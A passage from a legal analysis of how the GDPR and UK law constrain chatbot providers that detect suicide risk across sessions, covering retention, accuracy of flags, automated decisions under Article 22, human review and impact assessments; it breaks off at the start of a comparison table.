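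For police requests, Article 6(4) allows even an incompatible use if it rests on an EU or national law that is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as preventing or prosecuting crime. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* summarises a related case, in which a party to a civil dispute wanted to use a Swedish staff register kept for tax checks as evidence. The CJEU held that Article 6(3) and (4) applied to this change of purpose, so a court can't order disclosure merely because the document would be useful.

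A police officer who asks for one user's safety notes after a violent attack may be able to rely on a law that meets these conditions, but an officer who informally emails to ask for everyone with a score above 60 cannot. If a user threatens to kill a former partner, the provider may also report the threat without a request, since recital 50 treats reporting possible crimes as a legitimate interest. The provider would still need an Article 9 exception to include the user's mental-health profile, and the police can usually act on the threat without the profile.

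### When the provider can already see the danger

Purpose limitation can seem perverse in a case like the woman's. An engineer investigating a fault in ordinary memory might happen to read the three entries about her. The provider stored them only to personalise her answers, so a strict reading of the rule seems to require him to repair the fault and ignore what he has read. Critics can say that a rule meant to protect her would then leave her in danger without help.

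The law allows more in an emergency such as an overdose, when the vital-interests exception can apply. The chatbot can also answer a worrying message with care, since she uses it to get suitable answers. But the entries about her sleep, her job and her family don't show an emergency, and the engineer's discovery doesn't entitle the provider to search everyone else's memories.

A provider that wants to look for such patterns can avoid most of the problem by declaring a safety purpose from the start. It can ask for explicit consent to that purpose alone and keep the resulting notes in a separate store that its advertising, training and personalisation systems can't access. OpenAI's account of its safety summaries suggests this separation is technically possible, but outsiders can't tell from that account how well it works.

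This works well for new users but only partly for existing ones. A purpose announced today does not cover what the woman wrote last month, so the provider must ask her before searching those entries. If she refuses, the separate store doesn't help her, and the provider has to accept that it may miss a pattern.

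## Limiting what is inferred, kept and relied on

A user who agrees to safety notes has not agreed to unlimited ones, and the GDPR would not allow unlimited notes even if she had, because three principles in Article 5(1) apply whatever the legal basis. Data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Storage limitation allows a controller to keep data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Accuracy requires the controller to keep data up to date where necessary and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

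Article 25 requires the controller to build these principles into the system when designing and running it, taking account of cost and the available technology. The default settings must limit how much data the system collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. A provider breaks this rule if it keeps notes indefinitely by default, even if users can choose a shorter period.

The word "adequate" also sets a lower limit. If the provider in the running example deletes its notes after 14 days, it records sensitive facts about the woman but loses them before they can show the pattern, so the intrusion on her privacy serves no purpose.

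The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for keeping personal data. In the Digi case (*Case C-77/21*, 2022), the CJEU judged the retention period by the purpose, holding that Digi could keep its test database only for as long as it needed to run the tests and correct the errors.

### What *Schrems v Meta* means for a safety system

The strictest ruling on open-ended profiling is the CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024). Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Meta stored data on all his online behaviour rather than only what it needed. The Court held that data minimisation prevents a company from using, for targeted advertising, all the personal data it holds "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data". A passage quoted in the National Law Review calls unlimited storage for this purpose a "disproportionate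 interference" with users' rights. According to heise online's *ECJ*, the Court left the final decision on Meta's practices to the Austrian courts.

A provider can fairly object that data minimisation depends on the purpose, and that preventing suicide justifies using more data than advertising does. Meta also combined its own data with data from other websites and apps, whereas a chatbot provider might use only what people typed into its chatbot. The Meta judgment therefore doesn't show that a safety profile covering several months is unlawful.

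But the principle applies to every purpose, and a lasting risk score that draws on every conversation has both features the Court objected to. A safety provider could defend a longer retention period than an advertiser could, but it would struggle to defend indefinite retention.

The limit on types of data also applies here. A remark about feeling like a burden is relevant to suicide risk, while a recipe or a political opinion usually isn't. The limit is hard to apply when a model calculates a score from a whole chat history, because the provider may not know which remarks raised the score. Hanson also notes that there is little agreement about which signals best predict self-harm, so a provider can't copy an accepted list of relevant facts and has to test which ones its detector needs.

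### How well language models detect suicide risk

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence from real conversations. It audited 20,000 sessions from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. The users had agreed to share their data for research. A language model read each session four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the team counted a session as flagged if at least three of the four readings found something. To check the model, clinicians who couldn't see its results read a random 600 sessions.

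*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested models trained on helpline calls, one using the Arabic text and one using a machine translation into English. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao twelve invented series of five messages. Eight series built up to a suicidal crisis, and four described severe distress without suicidal intent. In one version of the test, the chatbot received only the latest message. In another, the prompt also restated all the earlier ones.

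| Study | What the model read | Risk it recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamatis and colleagues | Real sessions with a mental-health chatbot | 6 of 6 sessions | 5 of 594 sessions |
| *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* | Helpline calls in English translation | 16 of 18 high-risk calls | 6 of 42 other calls |
| *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* | The same calls in Arabic | 12 of 18 high-risk calls | 3 of 42 other calls |
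| Liu and colleagues | Invented messages, latest one only | 47 of 72 replies | 7 of 60 replies |
| Liu and colleagues | Invented messages, earlier ones restated | 61 of 72 replies | 13 of 60 replies |

Ash's perfect score is based on six sessions, so the true rate could be as low as 54%. The model in the table was also an auditing tool, run on sessions after they ended. Across the 20,000 sessions, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that Ash's live safety classifier had missed, although the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The helpline samples are so small that the difference between the two languages may be due to chance.

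False alarms also create work. In the first half of the Ash audit, the team sent clinicians every session that the live classifier had not flagged but at least one reading had. The team raised the threshold to three readings for the second half because the clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms.

Other results are less encouraging. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* tested models on patients' narratives about themselves. The best language model working without examples scored 0.731 for suicide risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The models did better with depression. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of mostly older models, found them adequate when the risk was very low or very high but unreliable in between, which is where the woman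 on day 33 falls.

Many studies also leave out the numbers a provider would need. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) found that few report how many people a model correctly flags and how many it wrongly flags at a threshold clinicians would use. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) call research on real-time detection in consumer chatbots "virtually nonexistent".

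### Whether earlier sessions improve detection

None of these studies compares a detector that can see earlier sessions with one that can't. The closest is OpenAI's internal testing of its safety summaries, which found more safe responses across separate conversations. OpenAI also reports that ordinary chats remained about as good as before and that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. It does not report how often a summary made the chatbot wrongly treat someone as suicidal.

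The test by Liu and colleagues suggests the same is true within one conversation. Restating the earlier messages raised recognition of risk from 65% to 85%, but it also raised false alarms from 12% to 22%. The restated version also told the chatbot to consider all the information, which may explain part of the gain. The false-alarm figures come from only four invented series.

When the same messages arrived one by one in an ordinary conversation, the chatbots recognised only 71% of the risk, even though they had the full history. This suggests that a short list of relevant remarks can work better than a long transcript. If so, a provider could detect more risk while collecting less data. The result is tentative because the chatbots differed. When the messages came one by one, Doubao was much worse at recommending help in time, but ChatGPT was no worse.

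Remembering a crisis also doesn't ensure good help afterwards. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, ran 14,256 simulations based on the donated chat histories of 22 people. Each covered 60 sessions, and most included a crisis halfway through. After a crisis, the assistant often gave advice before the simulated user was ready and frequently left out the follow-up clinicians expected. The study measured advice, not detection. Every assistant in it had memory, so it can't show whether one without memory would have done worse.

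A provider can therefore argue that earlier sessions probably help, but it can't yet cite independent evidence of how much they help or how far back it needs to look. This lack of evidence counts against the provider, because Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to show that it complies with the principles.

### Wrong flags and the duty of accuracy

In the earlier example of a service with a million users, only 1,350 of 11,335 flags, or about 12%, were correct. The example assumes that 0.15% of users are at risk, that the detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity), and that it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the other two.

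| Change | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13% |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 1,350 | about 999 | 57% |
| Specificity of 95% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 1% of users at risk | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth greatly increases the share of flags that are correct, while finding every person at risk hardly changes it. The last row also helps explain the Ash result, in which 6 of 11 flags were correct. About 1% of the sampled Ash sessions involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. With the same error rates in a population where 0.15% are at risk, about 15% of flags would be correct.

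Whether a wrong flag breaks the accuracy principle depends partly on what the provider records. In the example, the entry "User is suicidal" would be false for nearly nine in ten of the people flagged, while "The detector flagged this session, and about one flag in eight is correct" would be true for all of them. Under Recital 71, controllers that profile people should use suitable statistical methods and minimise the risk of errors, so a provider should at least measure its error rates and store the uncertainty with the flag.

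Careful wording isn't enough if the chatbot still treats every flagged user as suicidal for a month, because it is then relying on the flag as if it were a fact. Flags this unreliable can justify a gentle question or a helpline number, which do little harm to someone who doesn't need them. They give the provider much less reason to message the woman's sister without another check.

A human reviewer can provide that check. OpenAI gives a similar reason for reviewing possible threats of violence: automated systems may find a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. But to correct 9,985 wrong flags, reviewers must read the private conversations of 9,985 people who were never at risk. The provider should improve the detector before it hires more reviewers, because a better threshold spares most of these people that intrusion.

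The longer a service keeps its risk flags, the more people will have a false one on their account. Suppose the service scans everyone once a week and each scan wrongly flags a new random 1% of the people not at risk. If it never deletes a flag, about 41% of them, or some 406,000 people, will have at least one after a year. If each flag expires after four weeks, about 39,000 people will have one at any time. In reality, the same people would probably trigger false alarms repeatedly, for instance because they write crime novels or joke darkly, so fewer people would be affected, but their records would be the most misleading.

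### Whether a less intrusive design would do

Under the test the CJEU applied in *Meta Platforms*, data are not necessary for a purpose if the provider could reasonably achieve that purpose just as effectively in a less intrusive way. A provider therefore doesn't have to accept a much worse safety system merely because that system collects less data.

In-session detection is hard to replace. A helpline number at the bottom of every screen would involve no health data, but people soon stop noticing it, and it can't change how the chatbot answers. The provider should still ask whether it needs a separate detector, since the chatbot has to read the message anyway. A separate detector is justified if it catches cases that the chatbot misses, which the provider can measure without building profiles.

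Short-lived notes need a further justification, because the provider could instead rely on in-session detection and whatever ordinary memory the user has switched on. That may be enough for someone who states her intentions clearly, but it is less adequate for the woman in the example, whose warning signs appear across three sessions. In her case, the provider can make a reasonable case for notes, provided it writes them only about signs that matter and has some evidence to support how long it keeps them.

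Present evidence does not justify keeping a lasting risk score instead of dated notes. A provider would have to show that remarks from many months ago improve detection beyond what dated notes achieve, and no published study shows this. A score that falls automatically and is deleted after a fixed period would be easier to defend, but it would be much closer to a safety note.

The first alternative to a shared alert is to encourage the user to contact someone herself. If she doesn't, or if the danger is too urgent, an alert may be necessary, but it need not include the chat. A message saying that she may need support gives her sister enough reason to call. The reviewer needs more information than the sister to judge the case, but rarely the whole account history.

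### Technical controls

The provider can combine several controls, since each protects against a different problem.

| Control | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | An old remark affecting the user's chats for years | Harm from a wrong note before that date |
| Dated note in place of a score | A number that nobody can check | A reader learning private details |
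| Separate storage | Easy reuse for advertising or training | Misuse within the safety team |
| Restricted access | Curious staff or contractors reading notes | A wrong note changing the chatbot's replies |
| Processing on the user's device | A central collection that can leak or be sold | Someone else with access to the device reading it |
| Memory the user can see and edit | Mistakes that only the user would recognise | Mistakes about users who never look |

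An expiry date on a safety note works only if it also covers everything the system derived from the note. If a general summary of the user includes information from a safety note about insomnia, the system must delete that information from the summary when the note expires.

A note is easier to check and correct than a score. Someone can compare "Said on day 15 that she had lost her job" with the chat, and the provider can delete it once she finds work. Nobody can check a score of 65 in that way, or remove the effect of the lost job from it, unless the system has kept the inputs used to calculate it. However, a leaked score would reveal less about her life than a leaked note, which is a reason to keep notes short.

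A company can restrict access so that its staff see alerts but not the conversations behind them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system for business customers in which software looks for misuse across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI designed the system to detect misuse of its models, not suicide risk, and was still testing it with early customers in August 2026. A similar design for consumers could stop staff from reading about the woman's family, but an alert of "suicide risk, high" would still be health data about her.

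Processing on the user's phone offers stronger protection in principle, because the provider never receives the notes. But most large chatbots run on the provider's servers, so the provider still receives the messages. A realistic compromise is to store the notes on the phone and send a relevant one only when it would help answer a new message. The provider probably remains the controller, since it decides what the software looks for. A user who lost her phone would also lose her notes, and an abusive partner who knew her passcode could read them.

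Memory that users can edit would help with accuracy, but few people manage their memories closely. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the study of donated ChatGPT memories, found that 84% of the 2,050 entries were directly grounded in what the user had said, which leaves about 330 without such support. OpenAI's documentation said the system would not store sensitive information unless the user asked, which is hard to reconcile with the health details the study found. A provider that wants to comply with Article 25 therefore has to test what its system actually stores.

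Showing people their safety notes is more delicate. Someone who opens a settings page and finds "possible suicide risk" may feel watched or labelled. A note such as "You said that you felt like a burden to your family. We'll delete this on 12 May" is kinder and easier to correct. Some users will delete a note that might have helped them, but hiding the notes would do little to protect them, because under a system based on consent they can withdraw altogether.

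### Why a coded profile is still personal data

If a provider replaces the woman's name with "user 48213", her profile is pseudonymised under the GDPR, not anonymous. It remains personal data for anyone who can use additional information to identify her. The provider can do so because it holds her account details and the link between them and the code. The chatbot needs that link to find her notes when she writes again, so the provider can't make the profile truly anonymous to itself and still use it to help her.

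In July 2026, the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation that build on the CJEU's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the same dataset can be personal for the company that holds the key to identifying people and anonymous for an independent recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. This does not apply to processors, so a contractor that checks coded safety notes on the provider's instructions handles personal data if the provider can identify the users, even if the contractor can't. The article describes this distinction as hard to follow, since the contractor and the independent recipient may hold identical files.

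Even an independent recipient of chats can often identify someone from them. A note that mentions a small town, a rare job and a brother's divorce may identify a person without naming them. Anonymising health data is itself processing, so it requires a legal basis and an Article 9 exception.

Pseudonymisation is still worth doing because it limits the damage if somebody steals the notes, and Article 25 gives it as an example of protection by design. Truly anonymous results are more useful for long-term records. A provider can keep monthly counts of the notes it wrote long after deleting the notes, provided that each count covers too many people to reveal anyone.

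### The objection that deletion hides a gradual decline

The argument for keeping chatbot memory for a long time is that some people get worse slowly. A man may sleep badly in January, stop seeing friends in March and talk about giving away his guitar in June. A system that deletes its memory after 30 days will record these as three separate minor remarks and fail to detect the pattern the provider built it to find.

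The arithmetic seems to support this objection. Suppose the provider in the example acted only on people the detector flagged in two separate sessions, which would require it to remember the first flag. If the detector's errors were independent, it would correctly flag 1,215 people twice and wrongly flag about 100 twice. More than nine in ten of the people flagged would then be flagged correctly, instead of one in eight.

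Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that signs of psychological risk tended to recur in neighbouring replies and to appear together. It concludes that repeated detections can show a pattern that single ones miss. The study concerned risky behaviour by chatbots, but signs of risk in users' messages would probably cluster in the same way. A novelist who writes about suicide will set off the detector in every session, and the second flag adds almost no evidence of risk to the first.

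Where repetition is informative, the provider can detect it without keeping every conversation, by letting a new sign renew an older, related note. If notes last for 90 days, the man's poor sleep in January is still on record when a new sign appears in March, and both notes are still there in June. If no new sign follows someone's bad week in January, the notes from that week are gone by May. Renewals need a limit, such as a year, or people with lasting depression will end up with the permanent profile that the expiry date was meant to prevent.

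The provider could also test how much history it needs by running the same detector on 14, 30, 90 and 180 days of notes from volunteers' donated chat histories. It could then count the people the detector correctly finds and those it wrongly flags. If detection stops improving after 30 days, storage limitation rules out keeping notes for 90. Continued improvement would support a longer period much better than the general claim that more information is safer.

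Any system that limits how long it keeps notes will miss some slow declines in mental health. Keeping notes longer would catch a few of them, but it would also mean storing sensitive and often mistaken notes about a far larger number of people who were never in danger. The GDPR doesn't forbid a provider from keeping notes longer for this purpose, but it requires the provider to show that doing so detects more declines.

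## Testing whether a response is an automated decision

A provider's software might respond to a safety note, even a short and accurate one, by showing the user a helpline number, locking her account or alerting her sister. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such a response if the software decides on it without real human involvement, including by profiling, and the decision has legal effects on the user or "similarly significantly affects" her.

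Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, software alone makes it, and its effect is serious enough. A provider can score every user without making an automated decision, as long as nothing significant follows from the scores. It still needs a legal ground under Articles 6 and 9 to do so. Where Article 22 does apply, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) treats it as a prohibition in principle, so it protects users even if they don't know about it or complain.

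### The SCHUFA judgment

Lawyers usually call that case *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information to the lenders, who made the decisions.

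The CJEU held that producing a SCHUFA credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

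A suicide-risk score can work in the same way. Suppose a specialist firm scores the users of several companion apps, and the apps block almost everyone who scores above 60. The firm is then in SCHUFA's position, at least if it is a controller and does not merely follow the apps' instructions. Usually, though, one provider calculates the score and its own software locks the account. The lock is then plainly a decision, so there is little need to rely on *SCHUFA*.

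The judgment matters more when a person reviews the score before any response. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data-protection authority pointed out that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, as they use credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. Under *SCHUFA*, a score is probably a decision if the reviewer almost always follows it, but probably not if the reviewer weighs it together with the conversation and the user's own answers.

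### From a helpline number to a call to the police

The table assumes that software triggers each response and that nobody checks it first.

| Response | Does Article 22 probably apply? | Main counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline number | No | A wrong flag may upset someone who isn't at risk |
| Changing the chatbot's tone | No, for a few replies | Weeks of guarded answers may affect a vulnerable user's behaviour |
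| Restricting topics | Not usually, but a broad and lasting restriction might qualify | The user may rely on the chatbot for the very subject it refuses |
| Locking an account | Yes, unless the lock is brief | The user can open another chatbot |
| Alerting a parent or chosen contact | Yes | The contact decides what to do about it |
| Calling the police | Yes | The police decide whether to act |

Most of these answers depend on how serious the effect is, and the GDPR doesn't define how serious it must be. Recital 71 gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities ask whether a decision significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. A helpline number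 does none of these things, and the user can ignore it.

A Dutch ruling supports that answer. In March 2026 Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, decided a dispute between the bank bunq and a customer living in Spain. She wanted to stop a dubious company from collecting money from her account. The bank's chatbot suggested several options, and she chose to move her balance to a savings account. That account allowed only two withdrawals a month, and she spent more than two months without full access to her money. She claimed over 8,000 euros. She also asked the bank for information about automated decision-making and said she had received only AI-generated messages in reply.

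Kifid found no automated decision because the customer, not the bank or its chatbot, had decided to move the money. It added that using a chatbot for customer contact is not in itself automated decision-making under the GDPR. Kifid rejected her claim for damages but upheld her complaint about the information request, because the bank couldn't show that it had answered it properly and in time.

The ruling gives a provider little support for responses that go beyond showing a helpline number. Kifid made its general remark about chatbots as an aside, and its rulings bind only the parties to the dispute. The bunq chatbot offered choices without assessing the customer's health or doing anything to her account. Kifid's reasoning would not have applied if the chatbot had detected distress and frozen her savings.

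A change of tone is harder to judge because the user can't see it. One gentler reply on day 33 has little effect on the woman in the running example. If a lasting score made the chatbot cautious with her for months, she might conclude that it had become useless or that something was wrong with her, without learning that there was a decision to contest. That effect could be significant, but hard for her to prove.

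When a chatbot restricts topics, the extent of the restriction matters. Refusing to tell a user what dose of a drug is lethal withholds very little that she could fairly claim. But refusing for months to discuss her family or her state of mind may take away the only place where she talks about them. No court appears to have ruled on such a restriction, and a provider could reasonably reply that nobody has a right to discuss every subject with a chatbot.

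A permanent account lock is a clearer case. It ends the user's contract, and the 2018 guidelines give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Few chatbot users would lose their income, as those drivers did, but a user may lose years of stored work, and a suicidal user may lose a source of support when they most need it. A one-hour pause with a helpline number on the screen is much less likely to qualify.

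An alert to a parent or chosen contact has its main effect before the recipient decides what to do, which is a problem for the argument that the recipient makes the real decision. By the time the woman's sister decides whether to call, she already knows about the suspected suicide risk, and nobody can undo that. The effect may be worse for a teenager who is afraid of the parent who receives the alert.

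The argument that someone else makes the decision is stronger when the provider reports a user to the police, because they exercise their own judgment. Under *SCHUFA*, though, that argument largely fails if a report from the provider nearly always leads officers to visit the user. OpenAI has staff review cases before it contacts the police, a parent or a trusted contact, which takes these responses outside Article 22 if the review is real.

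### When human review is real

Under the 2018 guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant data. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court was not persuaded that staff played much more than a symbolic part in the deactivations.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads *SCHUFA* as setting a similar rule, that human involvement makes no difference if staff follow the score in almost every case. This inference is reasonable but goes a little further than the judgment. The CJEU did not examine how bank employees worked, because it had already found that SCHUFA's automated score was itself the decision.

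Review can become a formality when reviewers have little time for each flag. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, the detector raised 11,335 flags, of which about one in eight was correct. Suppose three reviewers have a week to read these flags and decide in each case whether to alert the user's contact. If each reviewer spends 30 hours on the task, they have about 29 seconds per flag.

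A person reads perhaps 115 words in 29 seconds. That is enough time to understand "I have taken all my pills," but not to open three sessions from the past five weeks and judge whether poor sleep, a lost job and a remark about being a burden belong together. A reviewer who sees the woman's score of 65 and her latest message will probably rely on the score.

Careful reviewers would reject most of this detector's flags, so a high approval rate would reveal the problem. If the reviewers approve 95% of the flags, they send about 10,770 alerts. At most 1,350 of those can be correct, so at least 9,400 people's contacts receive a false alarm. With an accurate detector, however, careful reviewers would also approve most flags. The provider can distinguish careful from careless review by mixing in cases that clinicians have already assessed and checking whether reviewers reject the incorrect flags.

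Spending ten minutes on every flag would take 63 reviewers, so it is cheaper to send fewer cases to review. The software could respond to most flags with a helpline number, which probably needs no review under Article 22, and pass on only the 500 most serious. The same three reviewers would then have almost 11 minutes for each case, enough to read the earlier remarks as well as the latest one.

The human review also has to happen before the decision takes effect. If software locks an account and a human looks at it only after the user appeals, the decision is still automated. The appeal is one of the safeguards that Article 22 requires for permitted automated decisions. OpenAI's Trusted Contact process passes this test because the review precedes the message. OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour, but that target limits only how long a case waits, so a regulator would still need to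 ask how long reviewers spend reading and how often they decide against an alert.

### The exceptions and the stricter rule for health data

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when an EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to have a human step in, to give her own view and to contest the decision.

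Article 22(4) removes most of this freedom for health data. A provider may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a) or for a substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g), and with suitable safeguards in either case. Because a suicide-risk label is health data, a provider can't justify an automatic lock merely by showing that its contract with the user requires one.

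In practice, an EU provider needs explicit consent to the automated decision itself. A user who agreed to safety notes so that the chatbot would answer more carefully has not agreed to let software lock her out. A user who named her sister as a contact could agree to automatic messages, but a right to contest a message is of little use after the sister has read it. The provider should therefore warn the user first and give her time to object, as Trusted Contact does when it tells the user that it may notify the contact.

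A national law could also permit automated alerts. Under *SCHUFA*, such a law must contain safeguards, including measures to reduce errors and a right to human intervention. It must also comply with the GDPR's general principles and its rules on legal bases. A law that only required providers to protect users at risk would not be enough.

Article 22(4) leaves out the exceptions for vital interests and health care. A clinic can use software to prepare risk assessments, but a clinician has to make any decision that significantly affects a patient unless the patient has given explicit consent. The omission seems harsh in emergencies. The vital-interests exception may allow a provider to send an ambulance after an overdose, but it does not allow software alone to make that decision.

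Even a short delay can be fatal, so critics could object that the rule puts procedure before saving lives. Most of the delay would come from having no reviewer on duty at night, since a reviewer needs only seconds to understand a plain message about an overdose. A provider that can't staff night shifts could ask users at sign-up for explicit consent to automatic emergency calls. Users who refuse would be less well protected unless a legislature changed the law.

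The position is stricter still for children. Recital 71 says that automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child. The 2018 guidelines don't treat this as an absolute ban, because it appears only in a recital, and they accept that protecting a child's welfare may sometimes justify an exception. An automatic alert to a parent might qualify, but the provider would still have to satisfy Article 22(4), and a default setting that nobody has expressly agreed to doesn't meet that requirement.

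### The right to an explanation

When a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet did not adequately explain the rating, and the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, so she could hardly work out what had counted against her.

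The Court held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm doesn't meet this duty, because most people couldn't follow it, and a company can't omit the explanation because its system is complex. It may help to tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

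For a lasting risk score, the explanation could be quite simple. Suppose the provider locks accounts with scores above 60 and the woman's score has reached 65. The provider could write: "We used what you told us about your sleep, your job and your family. Without your message on day 33, your score would have been 30 and we would not have locked your account." She can then answer that the remark about her family was a joke, or that she has found work.

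A provider that uses a language model as its detector may not know which remark affected the result. It can get a rough answer by rerunning the detector with each remark removed in turn. Asking the model for an explanation is easier but riskier, because the model can generate a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result, and the Court requires the company to explain the principles it actually applied.

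A provider might also fear that users who know the triggers will learn to avoid them, or that competitors will copy its method. The CJEU did not accept trade secrets as an automatic reason to refuse an explanation. If the provider believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the user may see. The judgment doesn't deal with users who might hide their distress, but that concern is a reason to explain the individual result without publishing a full list of warning phrases.

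### Changes in the EU and the UK

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a company may make them "only where" the contract, legal-authorisation or consent exception applies. The wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), along with a change to the contract exception that would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

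EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, objects that this moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The words "only where" still limit automated decisions to the same three situations, so the objection is stronger against the wider contract exception than against the new opening. Neither change would make much difference for suicide-risk profiles. The proposal doesn't change Article 22(4), so a provider still couldn't base an automated decision on health data merely because a contract required it. The wider exception would matter more for decisions based on ordinary data, such as automatically closing an account that sends spam.

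The change may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first draft compromise appeared to have dropped it. The Council agreed its position in October 2026, and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* doesn't mention Article 22 among the GDPR changes in that position. This is consistent with the change having been dropped but doesn't confirm it. The Parliament hasn't settled its own position and could still try to restore the change.

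The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. For ordinary data, a company can now make significant automated decisions on most legal bases if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, a company must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A company relying on three reviewers with 29 seconds per flag would therefore be no safer under UK law than under the EU's GDPR.

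The Act keeps a stricter rule for health data. A company needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This is somewhat looser than the EU rule would be for a suicide-risk label, but it still rules out most automatic locks and alerts without consent.

The Act also bars a company from leaving a significant decision to software alone if the processing behind it relies, even partly, on the "recognised" legitimate interest in safeguarding vulnerable people. A UK provider can therefore use this ground to look for teenagers at risk, but someone with time to read the conversation has to decide whether to tell a teenager's parents.

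## Carrying out the impact assessment and answering users

Before a provider launches a risk-detection system, it has to decide how long to keep safety notes, how many wrong flags to accept and how much time to give reviewers. Article 35 of the GDPR requires the provider to set out its reasoning in a data protection impact assessment. After launch, users can ask what the provider has recorded about them and challenge it.

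### When an assessment is compulsory

Article 35 requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Large-scale use of health data always meets this test, so a chatbot that screens a million users for suicide risk needs an assessment. Extensive profiling also always meets the test when it leads to decisions with significant effects, such as automatic account locks.

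For less obvious cases, the EU's data-protection authorities published guidelines in 2017 that list nine criteria. Meeting any two is usually enough to require an assessment. A cross-session risk profile meets at least five: it scores people, uses sensitive data, covers many users, concerns people who may be vulnerable and relies on new technology. In-session detection meets most of the same criteria, so a provider can't avoid the assessment by storing nothing. The UK has much the same rule, and Beard warns organisations there in *DPIA Template* that a missing assessment for an AI system is likely to be a "significant compliance red flag".

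The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures against them. A possible fine doesn't belong among these risks, because it would fall on the company. The provider must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate its users. People who have been suicidal could explain how it feels when a chatbot suddenly becomes cautious. For systems that process children's data, the Irish authority, as quoted by JD Supra, considers it necessary to consult experts in child development and child safety. No law requires the additional assessment for mental data that Ienca and Malgieri propose.

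### Comparing a safety note with a lasting score

Suppose the service with a million users scans everyone weekly, using the detector from the earlier example. The provider is choosing between safety notes that expire after 35 days, long enough to cover the woman's three sessions, and a score kept indefinitely on every account.

| Part of the assessment | Short-lived safety note | Lasting risk score |
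|---|---|---|
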